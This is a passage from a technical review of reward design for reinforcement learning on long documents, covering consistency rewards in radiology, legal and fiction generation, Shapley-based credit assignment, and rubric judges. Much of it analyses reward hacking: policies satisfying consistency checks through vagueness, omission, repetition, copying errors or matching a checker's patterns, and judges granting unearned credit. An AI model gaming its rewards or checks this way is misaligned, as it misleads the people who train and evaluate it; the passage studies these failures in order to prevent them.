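| A collapsed lung that isn't in the image | The same collapsed lung | 1 | Clinical and Impression |
| A little fluid on the left | A lot of fluid on the right | 1 | Clinical, if it compares such details |

The first report passes because an empty list can't contain anything missing from the Findings. The last one passes because the labels record only whether a condition is present, not its size or side.

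The Impression reward discourages an empty Impression. It adds w_c for including a correct diagnosis and subtracts w_c for omitting it, so leaving one out lowers the reward by 2w_c. If the Impression contains a correct diagnosis that is missing from the Findings, deleting it from the Impression would gain 1 point for consistency, which is a net gain on these two terms if w_c is below 0.5. The paper doesn't give the weights. Adding the diagnosis to the Findings would be better, since it gains the same point without the loss.

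The ablation indirectly tests whether the policy uses this escape. It trained the policy with only the base and consistency rewards, which do much less to discourage empty Impressions. If the policy had learned to make fewer diagnoses, F1 would probably have dropped, but it stayed at 0.368. So there is no sign that the policy used the escape, although the paper doesn't report how many diagnoses the Impressions contained.

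The Findings section may lack supervision, and this is harder to rule out. Only the base reward discourages listing many doubtful diagnoses there, and each extra diagnosis makes the consistency rule easier to satisfy.

The rule can also be too strict. A radiologist may describe a hazy patch in the Findings and conclude in the Impression that it is pneumonia. If the classifier has separate labels for the two, the rule treats this ordinary inference as a conflict. The policy can avoid the penalty by writing "pneumonia" in both sections, which blurs the difference between observation and conclusion. The paper doesn't give the share of radiologists' own reports that pass, which would be useful to know.

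A one-way rule works when a section uses only some of the material in another. In the trial report, the Results should support everything in the Conclusion, but the Conclusion doesn't need to repeat every result. Numbers need a stricter, two-way rule. If the Methods section gives the number of participants enrolled as 412, any other section that gives this number must match it.

### A chain of legal conclusions

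Some documents have more than two parts that depend on one another. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained models to predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases in four written steps: the facts, the articles of law that apply, the charge and the sentence. Each step should follow from the one before. The reward is a weighted sum of three scores, for the correct legal outcome, for including all four steps, and for consistency:

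R_consistency = (S_FA + S_AC + S_CS) / 3

- S_FA scores the link from facts to articles. A simple statistical model estimates how probable each cited article is, given the facts of the case, and the score is the average.
- S_AC scores the link from articles to charges. Each cited article gets 2 if it directly governs one of the charges, 1 if the connection is indirect and 0 if there is none. The score is the average divided by 2.
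- S_CS scores the link from charge to sentence. It is 1 for the most typical sentence for that charge and falls as the sentence becomes less typical.

For example, if one cited article governs the charge and another is indirectly relevant, S_AC is (2 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

This design fixes one flaw in the radiology rule, which gives full marks to an empty Impression. Here, a response that cites no articles or gives no charge gets 0 for the links that depend on them. S_FA also uses the facts in the case file instead of the policy's own summary of them, so the policy can't raise the score by changing its summary to fit the articles. But mistakes in the summary don't lower the score either.

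A flawed document can still score well under these formulas. The probabilities of all the possible articles add up to 1, so two cited articles can average at most 0.5. If the facts make one article 60% probable and another 40%, citing both gives an S_FA of 0.5, while citing only the first gives 0.6. Omitting a relevant article can therefore raise the consistency score. Adding charges can never lower S_AC, because only the strongest link for each article counts. S_CS favors a typical sentence even in an unusual case, such as one with serious aggravating circumstances.

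As in radiology, the reward for the correct outcome discourages these shortcuts. If two articles apply and the policy cites only one, its article reward is 0.5 instead of 1.

In a blind study, three legal experts rated the reasoning in 800 test cases, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.64 to 0.72. This correlation is strong for such simple formulas, but a policy could still improve the score without improving the reasoning. Kang and colleagues report that the complete method improved both predictions and reasoning on three Chinese benchmarks.

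Other rewards for structured documents treat consistency less directly. *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (2026) trains a model to write whole court judgments. Its structure reward compares the reasoning and judgment sections separately with those of a real judgment and averages the two similarities. Like SD-GRPO's reference texts, this only indirectly encourages the sections to agree with each other. *OUTLINEFORGE* (2026), a method for scientific writing, aims to reward coverage, structure, coherence, factual accuracy and correct citations. A conflict between two sections could affect several of these qualities, so it is hard to tell how much consistency counts.

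### Chapters that have to fit the story

Wan and Chen used an LLM judge to score consistency in novels, because a novel has no fixed list of diagnoses or charges that its chapters must agree on. Their structured record of characters, past events and unresolved promises works without training, but they also tested whether reinforcement learning could help a small model write better with it.

The policy, Qwen3.5-4B, receives the outline and the record, and can use tools to look up earlier chapters. It writes one chapter and then updates the record. The training stories come from 256 premises, each planned at four lengths from 10,000 to 100,000 words. The untrained model wrote the first nine chapters of every story in advance, and the policy continues from a point among them. At each training step, it writes eight versions of the next chapter for each of 32 starting points.

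The reward for a chapter is

R = L × [½ × (C + Q) / 2 + ½ × S]

where L is 1 if the chapter's length is within 20% of the target and 0 if it isn't. Separate judges give scores from 0 to 1 for consistency with earlier chapters (C), writing quality (Q) and the accuracy of the update to the record (S). The reward is also 0 if the policy doesn't finish both the chapter and the update.

Consistency therefore makes up a quarter of the reward. Under the judge's instructions, only a chapter without continuity errors can score 9 or 10 out of 10, and one with an explicit contradiction can score at most 4. If the training program divides these scores by 10, a contradiction in an otherwise flawless chapter lowers the reward by at least 0.125. A chapter could make up for this by scoring 0.5 higher on writing quality or 0.25 higher on the update.

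The update score, S, has the largest weight. Each training episode ends after one chapter, so C can't penalize a confusing chapter for the errors it causes later. S partly compensates for this by rewarding an accurate record, which makes the next chapter easier to write consistently.

The researchers tested the policy on 20 new prompts for stories of 10,000 words:

| Training steps | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Error types per 10,000 words | Writing quality (out of 10) |
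|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6 | 9.6 | 4.80 |
| 16 | 16.8 | 9.5 | 4.60 |
| 32 | 14.4 | 9.3 | 4.86 |
| 48 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 5.20 |

By step 48, reported contradictions had fallen by 22% and writing quality had risen slightly, so the policy didn't become more consistent by writing noticeably worse stories. It still made nearly twice as many contradictions per 10,000 words as two much stronger models using the same kind of record, though those models' stories came from a larger set of prompts.

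Most of the improvement came in the last 16 steps, and step 16 was worse than the start. With only 20 stories, some of this is probably noise. In the researchers' main experiments, contradiction density had a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 4 across stories. If the spread were the same here, each average would have a standard error of 0.7 to 1.0, and a fall of 3.5 would be larger than chance usually produces. But the small model makes more errors, so its stories probably vary more. Wan and Chen stress that the results come from one model and one training run, and that they used the same 20 prompts to compare checkpoints.

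They also make no claim about longer stories. Their 100,000-word stories have 40 chapters, and the policy practised writing only the first ten. The earlier chapters in the training data came from the untrained model, which contradicted itself about 16 times per 10,000 words. The policy must often have had to continue a story that already contained two incompatible facts, so no new chapter could be consistent with both.

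The experiment can't show whether the consistency score caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't train a policy without it. The writing and update scores might have produced much of the improvement. The evaluation is more independent than in the radiology experiment, since a larger judge with different instructions counted the contradictions. But both judges belong to the DeepSeek-V4 family and may miss the same contradictions, and no human readers checked the stories.

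### Consistency inside an overall preference

A reward can also include consistency as part of an overall judgement of quality instead of scoring it separately. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that compares two continuations of a story. Before choosing one, the model writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality, emotional effect, consistency with the characters' profiles and faithfulness to the outline.

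The researchers started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories and professional screenwriters' choice of the better story in each pair. The screenwriters gave no reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis of each pair. They kept about 1,400 analyses in which Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriters regardless of which story came first. They fine-tuned the reward model on these analyses, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one.

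On 500 new pairs, the finished model agreed with expert screenwriters 68.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 62.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%, and a conventional reward model of the same size 54.1%, barely better than guessing. Writing an analysis first seems to help considerably.

To train a 72-billion-parameter story model, the program picks one story from each group at random as a reference and compares the others with it. A story gets +1 if the reward model ranks it above the reference and −1 if it ranks it below. The reference gets 0. A contradiction affects this reward only if it changes which story ranks higher. If the judge ranked rollout 1 of the trial report higher for its clear writing, the conflict between 412 and 421 would not lower the reward.

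On 300 prompts, human readers preferred the resulting stories to the fine-tuned model's in 72.4% of comparisons and preferred the fine-tuned model's in 17.5%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same prompts, the resulting stories won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%. They won 62.7% against stories from a policy trained the same way but with the conventional reward model.

These results measure overall preference. Li and colleagues say they collected separate coherence ratings but don't publish them. The training stories were excerpts of at most 2,000 characters, so the policy learned to fit a short passage to its outline and character profiles rather than to keep distant chapters consistent. Similarly, SH-PRM's coherence score improved reports, but nobody counted the contradictions in them.

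### Cheap ways to satisfy the reward

A writer can avoid contradictions by checking facts carefully, or by making fewer statements that could conflict. A reward that only counts conflicts pays equally for both. These are the most obvious shortcuts for the trial report:

| Shortcut | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Every section says that "several hundred" people took part | Inferred |
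| Omission | Only Methods gives the number enrolled | Observed under a different reward, inferred for consistency |
| Repetition | Results repeats whole sentences from Methods | Observed under a different reward, inferred for consistency |
| Copying an earlier error | Methods wrongly gives 421, and every later section does the same | Observed without training, inferred as a result of training |
| Matching the checker's patterns | Every section ends with "Number enrolled: 412" | Similar behavior observed under a consistency reward |

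The incentive to be vague or leave things out can be large even if the policy is fairly accurate. Suppose four sections each give the number enrolled, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. All four will be right in only 81% of reports. If just one section gives the number, no other section can contradict it, so the consistency reward rises by 19 percentage points without any improvement in accuracy.

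Rewarding accuracy has led a model to omit content from radiology reports. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried several rewards for matching a reference report. Training with one of them, RadGraph F1, improved only that measure and led to very short reports. LongWriter-Zero's policy, trained with a reward for length, sometimes repeated passages to reach the target length. Repetition would work at least as well under a consistency reward, because two identical sentences never conflict.

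In one of the story experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a horror story using Wan and Chen's structured record. A priest's superior is Bishop Armitage in the first chapter and Bishop Haldane from the fifth onwards. The record stored the second name, and later chapters copied the error. After that, a checker that compared each new chapter only with the record would find no conflict. The model had not been trained to follow the record, but a reward for agreeing with it would reinforce this behavior. Wan and Chen suggest checking each new entry in the record against the original chapters before later chapters rely on it.

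*CLARity* (2025), which rewards models for consistent reasoning, provides the most direct evidence of a policy learning a shortcut under a consistency reward. The paper tested replacing its usual scorer with a program that searched for fixed patterns of words. The policy learned to write shorter responses in a set format that matched the patterns. Its accuracy fell by 11.4% on the validation set, and it barely improved on other subjects. The shorter responses were partly a form of omission, which makes it more plausible that a policy rewarded for consistency within a document would also learn to leave content out.

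One remedy is to divide the consistency score by the number of statements required instead of the number present. If four sections should give the number enrolled but only two do, and agree, the score falls from 2/2 to 2/4. Vague statements can count as missing. This method requires a list of facts that each section should contain, which a checklist or detailed outline could provide, and it would still miss conflicts over anything not on the list.

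Another remedy is to limit how much a policy can earn from consistency alone. *MOCC-R1* (2026), a method for training models to write counselors' replies, scores how well the model's plan and its execution hold together, takes the lower of the two scores as r_consistency, and uses it as a multiplier:

r_final = r_outcome × [α + (1 − α) × r_consistency]

Here r_outcome is the reply's quality score, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, an inconsistent reply loses up to half its reward. The reward for a consistent reply never exceeds its quality score.

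Suppose one report scores 0.3 for quality and 1 for consistency, and another scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for consistency. Adding the scores gives each report 1.3. The multiplier gives the first report 0.3 and the second 0.6, so the policy can't make up for an empty report by avoiding every conflict. Unlike a strict gate, the multiplier also keeps some reward for good writing when the consistency score is zero. But it prevents vagueness only if the quality scorer gives vague reports lower scores.

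### Agreement and truth

Even a perfect consistency score wouldn't show that a report is correct. Suppose the hospital records show that 412 people enrolled in the trial, and the policy writes four versions of the report:

| Version | Methods | Results | Conclusion | Agreement | Share of sections with the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 412 | 421 | 421 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Consistently wrong | 421 | 421 | 421 | 1 | 0 |
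| Consistently right | 412 | 412 | 412 | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | several hundred | several hundred | several hundred | 1 | 0 |

If the reward measures only agreement, the contradictory version gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each. Training then reinforces the wrong figure as strongly as the right one. It also discourages the contradictory version, which is the only one besides the correct version that contains the true number.

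The policy may also learn the wrong figure, 421, more easily than the correct one, 412. Starting from the contradictory version, it can make the sections agree by changing one number to 421 or two numbers to 412, and the reward is no higher for changing two.

Adding the last column to the agreement score gives totals of 0.33, 1, 2 and 1, and the advantages become −1.26, −0.14, +1.54 and −0.14. Training now reinforces only the correct report and slightly discourages the two whose sections agree without giving the true figure.

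Whether a consistency reward also needs a check against an outside source depends on the document. The radiology and legal rewards check the output's parts against each other and also compare the output with a radiologist's report or an actual judgment. In a novel, the text itself establishes most of the facts, so accuracy is almost entirely a matter of agreeing with earlier chapters. A factual report is more like the radiology case, because readers will use its numbers outside the document.

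If every section correctly reports the same source, the sections also agree about whatever the source covers. This may be why the Impression reward improved consistency more than the consistency reward did. A separate consistency reward is most useful for details that the source doesn't settle, such as whether the treated patients are called "group A" throughout, whether a term keeps its definition, and whether the analysis promised in Methods appears in Results.

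## Deciding which section to charge for a contradiction

A contradiction involves a pair of sections, but section-level training needs a number for each section. In the trial report, Methods gives the number of participants as 412, while Results and the Conclusion give 421. If each conflicting pair adds 1 to the penalty, the Methods–Results and Methods–Conclusion pairs produce a total penalty of 2. How the training program divides this penalty among the five sections affects what the policy learns.

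### Four ways to charge a penalty of 2

| Rule | Summary | Methods | Results | Discussion | Conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the later section of each pair | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Charge every section the full penalty | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Remove one section at a time | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

SH-PRM, from Xu and colleagues, in effect penalizes the later section, because its coherence score compares each section only with the text before it. This makes some sense, since the policy had the earlier number in its input when it wrote the later one. But under this rule, as under LongDPO's memory check, the earlier number counts as correct, so the policy learns to repeat it even when it is wrong.

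Applying the full penalty to every section is the same as subtracting it from a document-level reward, so it also penalizes the Summary and the Discussion. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that call tools and then write a summary, where the reward for the summary also trains the tool calls.

The third rule removes a section, counts the remaining conflicts and charges the section for the difference. Without Methods there are no conflicts, so Methods gets 2. Without Results there is still one, so Results gets 1. The charges for all sections add up to 4, twice the number of conflicts, because removing either section of a pair eliminates their conflict. If the program adds these charges to a score for writing quality, consistency has twice the intended weight. A conflict that needs three sections would count three times.

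The *Shapley value*, from game theory, avoids this by adding the sections one at a time and averaging over every possible order. Each section's charge is the average number of conflicts it creates when it joins the sections already there:

| Order | Added by Methods | Added by Results | Added by Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, Results, Conclusion | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Methods, Conclusion, Results | 0 | 1 | 1 |
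| Results, Methods, Conclusion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conclusion, Methods, Results | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Results, Conclusion, Methods | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Conclusion, Results, Methods | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Summary and the Discussion never add a conflict, so they get 0 and don't affect the other averages. The general formula for section i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

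where n is the number of sections, S is any set of sections that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of sections in it, and v is the penalty for a set of sections. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the sections in S come before i.

A report with five sections has 32 possible sets of sections, and one with ten has 1,024, so scoring every set with a judge would take many model calls. When each penalty belongs to one pair of sections, each section in the pair is charged half the penalty, because each comes second in half of the orders. Once a detector has compared the pairs, computing the Shapley charges takes no further model calls.

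Researchers had already applied this idea to contradictory data. *The Shapley Value of Inconsistency Measures for Functional Dependencies* (2020) uses it to divide responsibility for inconsistency among the entries in a database, and cites earlier work by Hunter and Konieczny on contradictory statements. The charges depend on how the total penalty is defined. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) describes one measure that is 1 if there is any inconsistency and another that depends on how many entries must be removed to restore consistency. For the trial report, both measures give a total penalty of 1. The Shapley charges become 0.67 for Methods and 0.17 each for Results and the Conclusion, so Methods' share of the penalty rises from half to two thirds.

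### When the majority is wrong

The Shapley rule charges Methods the most because it disagrees with two sections, regardless of whether its figure of 412 is correct. If the hospital records show that 412 people enrolled, Methods is the only correct section, but the rule charges it twice as much as each of the wrong ones.

The Shapley value is effectively a majority rule. If *a* sections give the right figure and *b* sections give the same wrong one, each right section gets *b*/2 and each wrong section gets *a*/2. If all four other sections gave 421, Methods would get 2 and the others 0.5 each. A majority is weak evidence in a report because later sections often repeat numbers from earlier ones, so one mistake in Results can reappear in the Discussion and the Conclusion. When only two sections disagree, each gets 0.5, which doesn't show which one is wrong.

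Asking a language model to name the faulty section may not help much. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested whether models could identify where a defect had entered a chain of agents. When the defect was an omission, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link in 95% of cases, wherever the omission had occurred. Its answers contained 0.046 bits of information about the faulty link, out of the roughly 2.3 bits needed to identify it, compared with 0.715 bits for a Claude model. Both models could decline to answer but almost never did.

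*My FAULT* (2026) uses an agent's diagnosis of its own failures to assign credit. In 82 of 300 failed runs (27%), its largest penalty fell on the step that an independent judge considered decisive. That is better than chance but still low, and the judge may have been wrong in some cases.

A source or reference answer can show which section is at fault. *MAS-OPD* (2026), a method for training several cooperating models, deals with conflicts such as a program's output differing from the output a test case expects. It checks each value against a reference available during training, so a failed check identifies the model responsible. It never compares the two values directly, which would show only that they disagree.

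In the trial report, the program could check all three figures against the hospital records. If the records show 412, Methods should get no charge, and Results and the Conclusion should get 1 each. If they show 421, Methods should get the full 2. *Towards Inconsistency Measurement in Business Rule Bases* (2019) makes a related adjustment to Shapley charges, arguing that items that must stay as they are should get no blame.

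A source can also show where an error began. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes in research reports back through the agents that produced them. It checks whether an agent's output agrees with that agent's inputs. If they agree, it checks the agents that supplied those inputs, and continues back until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

In the trial report, this search might find that the Conclusion copied 421 correctly from Results, but Results misreported the hospital records. Results would then get the full penalty of 2, and the Conclusion would get none. This is reasonable if the Conclusion is only supposed to summarize the report. But if the policy also had the hospital records when it wrote the Conclusion, penalizing that section too would encourage the policy to check them.

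Many contradictions have no outside source to settle them. In a novel, charging the later chapter is usually a sensible default, because the earlier one established the fact. When sections use labels such as "group A" and "group B" inconsistently, it may not matter which section changes, so splitting the charge equally is reasonable.

### Rewriting a section and scoring again

Deleting a section is an artificial test, because a report without Methods could lose points for reasons unrelated to the contradiction. A more realistic test is to have the policy write several new versions of the section from the same preceding text. The program inserts each version into the report, holds the other sections fixed and scores the result:

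charge = penalty for the original report − average penalty with the new versions

A positive charge means that the original section caused more conflict than the policy's usual attempts. But holding the other sections fixed can give misleading results:

| Change to the report | Methods | Results | Conclusion | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | 421 | 421 | 2 |
| Correct Results | 412 | 412 | 421 | 2 |
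| Correct the Conclusion | 412 | 421 | 412 | 2 |
| Leave the number out of Results | 412 | None | 421 | 1 |
| Put the wrong number in Methods | 421 | 421 | 421 | 0 |
| Correct Results and rewrite what follows | 412 | 412 | 412 | 0 |

Correcting Results resolves its conflict with Methods but creates one with the Conclusion, so the penalty stays at 2. Leaving the number out or making Methods wrong lowers the penalty, so training would reinforce two of the shortcuts described earlier.

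The policy wrote the old Conclusion after a Results section that contained 421, and may have copied the number from there. It might well have written 412 if Results had been correct. Measuring the full effect of a new Results section therefore requires the policy to rewrite the Discussion and the Conclusion too. This addresses the earlier objection that separate section scores don't capture a section's effect on later ones.

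*Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) shows why a single failed example isn't enough to assign responsibility. Suppose a run contains two errors and fails. Either error alone may have been enough to cause the failure, or it may have taken both. Correcting one error would prevent the failure only in the second case, but the original run looks the same in both cases.

Rewriting requires a lot of computation. Writing nine new versions of each section in a five-section report is as much work as writing nine complete reports. If the policy also rewrites every later section, as in the earlier calculation for SH-PRM, it writes 135 sections, the equivalent of 27 reports. Either way, the program also has to score 45 altered versions of each rollout.

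Deletion takes much less compute than regeneration because the model only has to process existing text, not write new text. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) makes the same comparison for its own method, which hides parts of a text to estimate their importance.

One way to generate fewer sections is to rewrite only from those involved in a detected conflict. For the trial report, restarting at Methods, Results and the Conclusion would require generating 9 × (4 + 3 + 1) = 72 sections instead of 135. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) supports this kind of selection, arguing that restarting is useful where the policy could have done significantly better.

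A language model can also estimate what would have happened without the section. Zhang describes a method called C3 that does this for an agent's individual turns, and recommends treating the estimates as approximations unless researchers have checked them against real reruns.

Real reruns aren't exact either. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that giving a model the same preceding text again can produce slightly different probabilities for the next token, because of rounding in the calculations. For whole sections, this probably adds less noise than the random choice of words.

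### Testing fresh continuations

None of the main experiments with these credit rules used contradictions between sections. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested fresh continuations on math problems. At each step of a solution, the policy writes nine continuations to the end, and the share with correct answers estimates the chance of success from that point. A step's advantage is how much it changes this chance. If four of nine continuations succeed before a step and seven succeed after it, the advantage is 7/9 − 4/9 = +0.33.

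The continuations replace the value network that ordinary PPO uses to make these estimates. For most of training, that network performed close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Most steps had little or no effect on whether the policy solved the problem.

VinePPO achieved higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several other methods on two sets of math problems. These are its results for matching PPO's best accuracy on the harder set:

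| Model | Time per step, PPO | Time per step, VinePPO | Reduction in steps | Reported reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 seconds | 380 seconds | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 seconds | 583 seconds | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The numbers for the larger model are consistent with one another. For the smaller model, one-ninth as many steps, each taking 4.75 times as long, would make training only 1.9 times faster, not 3.0 times. Either way, the extra computation saved more time than it took.

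The same method would divide the trial report's penalty differently from the four rules above. Suppose that after the correct Methods section, one of nine continuations contains two conflicts and the others contain none, for an average penalty of 0.22. Once Results gives 421, the report will have two conflicts whichever of the two figures the Conclusion repeats. If all nine continuations from that point repeat one of the figures, the average penalty rises to 2. The method charges Results for the increase of 1.78 and charges the Conclusion nothing, since either figure would have left the penalty at 2.

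This works well when Methods is right. If Methods is wrong but the policy tends to return to the figure in the hospital records, many continuations will contradict Methods, and it will get part of the penalty. But if the policy always copies Methods, the continuations will agree with one another, and the wrong number will go unpenalized unless it is also checked against a source.

Nine continuations also give only a rough estimate of the chance of a contradiction. If the true chance is 50%, the standard error is about 17 percentage points, so the method could easily miss a section that raises the chance by ten points.

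### Testing Shapley credit

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward model's score among the tokens, phrases or sentences of a text. To score a subset of these parts, it replaces the others with blanks. To avoid scoring every possible subset, it groups neighboring parts and mostly adds or removes each group as a block.

They compared this with giving the whole reward at the end and with spreading it evenly over the tokens. These are the average reward scores on test prompts, over five training runs:

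| Task | Maximum length | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 24 tokens | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 53 tokens | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 256 tokens | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The policies were trained to maximize this kind of reward, so independent judgments are more informative than these scores. In comparisons judged by language models, the Shapley-trained policy beat the one rewarded at the end 61.2% of the time for summaries and 56.3% for helpful answers. Larger units also made training faster. On the summaries, 1,000 training steps took 7 GPU hours with phrases and 48 with single tokens. The rewards were similar, though each method was run only once.

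Cao and colleagues note that the reward model must be able to score incomplete text. This matters less when counting contradictions, because a missing section can't conflict with anything.

They also prove that dividing the reward this way doesn't change which policy is best, because the shares add up to the original score. But an update can still credit the wrong part. PPO trains a token on the rewards that come after it, since a token normally can't affect an earlier reward. Shapley shares break that assumption, because Methods' charge depends on Results, which is written later. In the trial report, the charges from Methods onwards add up to 2, while those from Results onwards add up to 1. Tokens in Results are therefore trained on a smaller penalty than tokens in Methods, even if Results introduced the error.

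Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, combined Shapley values with fresh continuations to train a model for negotiation and other social conversations. Their program removes some of the model's remarks along with the replies to them, then continues the conversation from what is left. On 14 difficult scenarios, GPT-4o rated how well the model achieved its goals on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Credit rule | Goal score |
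|---|---|
| A language model divides the credit | 6.68 |
| Fresh continuations only | 6.89 |
| Shapley values only | 6.96 |
| Both | 7.18 |

The differences are small for a test with 14 scenarios, and the paper gives no error margins. The Shapley-only result is also hard to interpret because, according to the paper, this version used the original conversation's final score as the value of every set of remarks. If so, removing a remark from a larger set would never change the value, and the Shapley values couldn't be used to tell useful remarks from useless ones.

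The full method samples up to 200 sets of remarks per conversation and continues each one twice, but Feng and colleagues do this only once, to create training data for a reward model that then scores individual remarks directly. A similar model could learn to predict how much to charge each section for a contradiction, which would avoid rewriting every report during training. It would still need the rest of the report as input, and it would learn the majority rule's mistakes if the charges it was trained on came from agreement alone.

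## When the scorer is fooled or the rubric leaves something out

Every rule for combining rewards depends on accurate scores that together cover what readers care about. But a judge may credit something that isn't in the text, and a quality that none of the scores measure may get worse.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied these two failures separately. They trained models to answer medical and science questions in at most 2,000 tokens. The answers had no fixed sections, so any lesson for long reports is an inference.

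### One judge for training, three for checking

The reward in the study comes from a weighted rubric written for each prompt:

R = [Σ w_k g_k + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k)] / Σ |w_k|

The first sum covers desirable criteria and the second covers undesirable ones, which have negative weights. The judge sets g_k to 1 if criterion k is true of the text and to 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

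A rubric for the trial report might give these results for two drafts:

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number enrolled | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Reports side effects | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how missing data were handled | 2 | Yes | No |
| Methods and Results agree on the number enrolled | 2 | No | Yes |
| Calls the drug safe for children | −1 | No | No |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

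If GRPO compared only these two drafts, neither would get an advantage. But if the judge wrongly decides that draft A's sections agree, A's reward rises to 1.0. A then gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1, so a single mistake trains the policy to prefer the contradictory draft.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores never entered the reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

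| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share in medicine also started near 39% under the weak judge and rose by about 25 points.

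The share of mistaken credits can rise because genuine improvements become rarer, even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. If 60 new credits are genuine and 40 are mistaken, the share is 40%. If genuine credits later fall to 20 while mistaken ones stay at 40, it rises to 67%. Either way, the training reward becomes a poor guide to progress. Under the weak judge, the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising.

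The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper puts this loss at 25% of the gain, but it is 19% when calculated from the published scores. Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

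The panel also makes mistakes. When medical and science experts graded a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them about as well as the panel members did, with an F1 score of about 80 out of 100 compared with their 79 to 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. Some of the credits that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct.

### How judges credit what isn't there

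Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 mistaken credits, and sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples in the last column are inferred for the trial report:

| Mistake | Share | What the judge does | How it could hide an inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Accepts some of several required parts | Finds 412 in Methods and never checks Results |
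| Treating the implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Infers a statement that the text doesn't make | Assumes Results contains the analysis by age because Methods promises it |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea or the right general topic | Accepts the number screened in place of the number enrolled |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same. The most common specific mistake, at 32.9%, was accepting a criterion when only one of its two required conditions was met, even though both judges had instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet.

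A criterion about agreement between sections is always compound, because the judge has to find a statement in one section, find its counterpart in another and compare them. This may make it especially prone to the most common mistake. Splitting it into smaller criteria helps only partly. If one criterion checks that Methods gives a number and another checks that Results gives one, a report with contradictory numbers would pass both, so the judge still has to compare the numbers.

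Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether judges need to see the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 then deleted everything that met the criterion and left the generic statements in place. As a control, it deleted generic statements and kept the required content. These are the shares of credits that survived:

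| Training judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A careful judge would withdraw nearly every credit in the first column. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, but the judge gave full credit to an answer that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions. Fan and Yoon call this *vacuous credit*. Some of the edited answers may still have contained traces of the required content, but that probably doesn't explain rates this high.

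The same test would work for a consistency criterion. A developer could delete the number enrolled from Results and see whether the judge still marks Methods and Results as consistent. Changing the number to 421 would show whether the judge compares the two values.

### What the rubric doesn't measure

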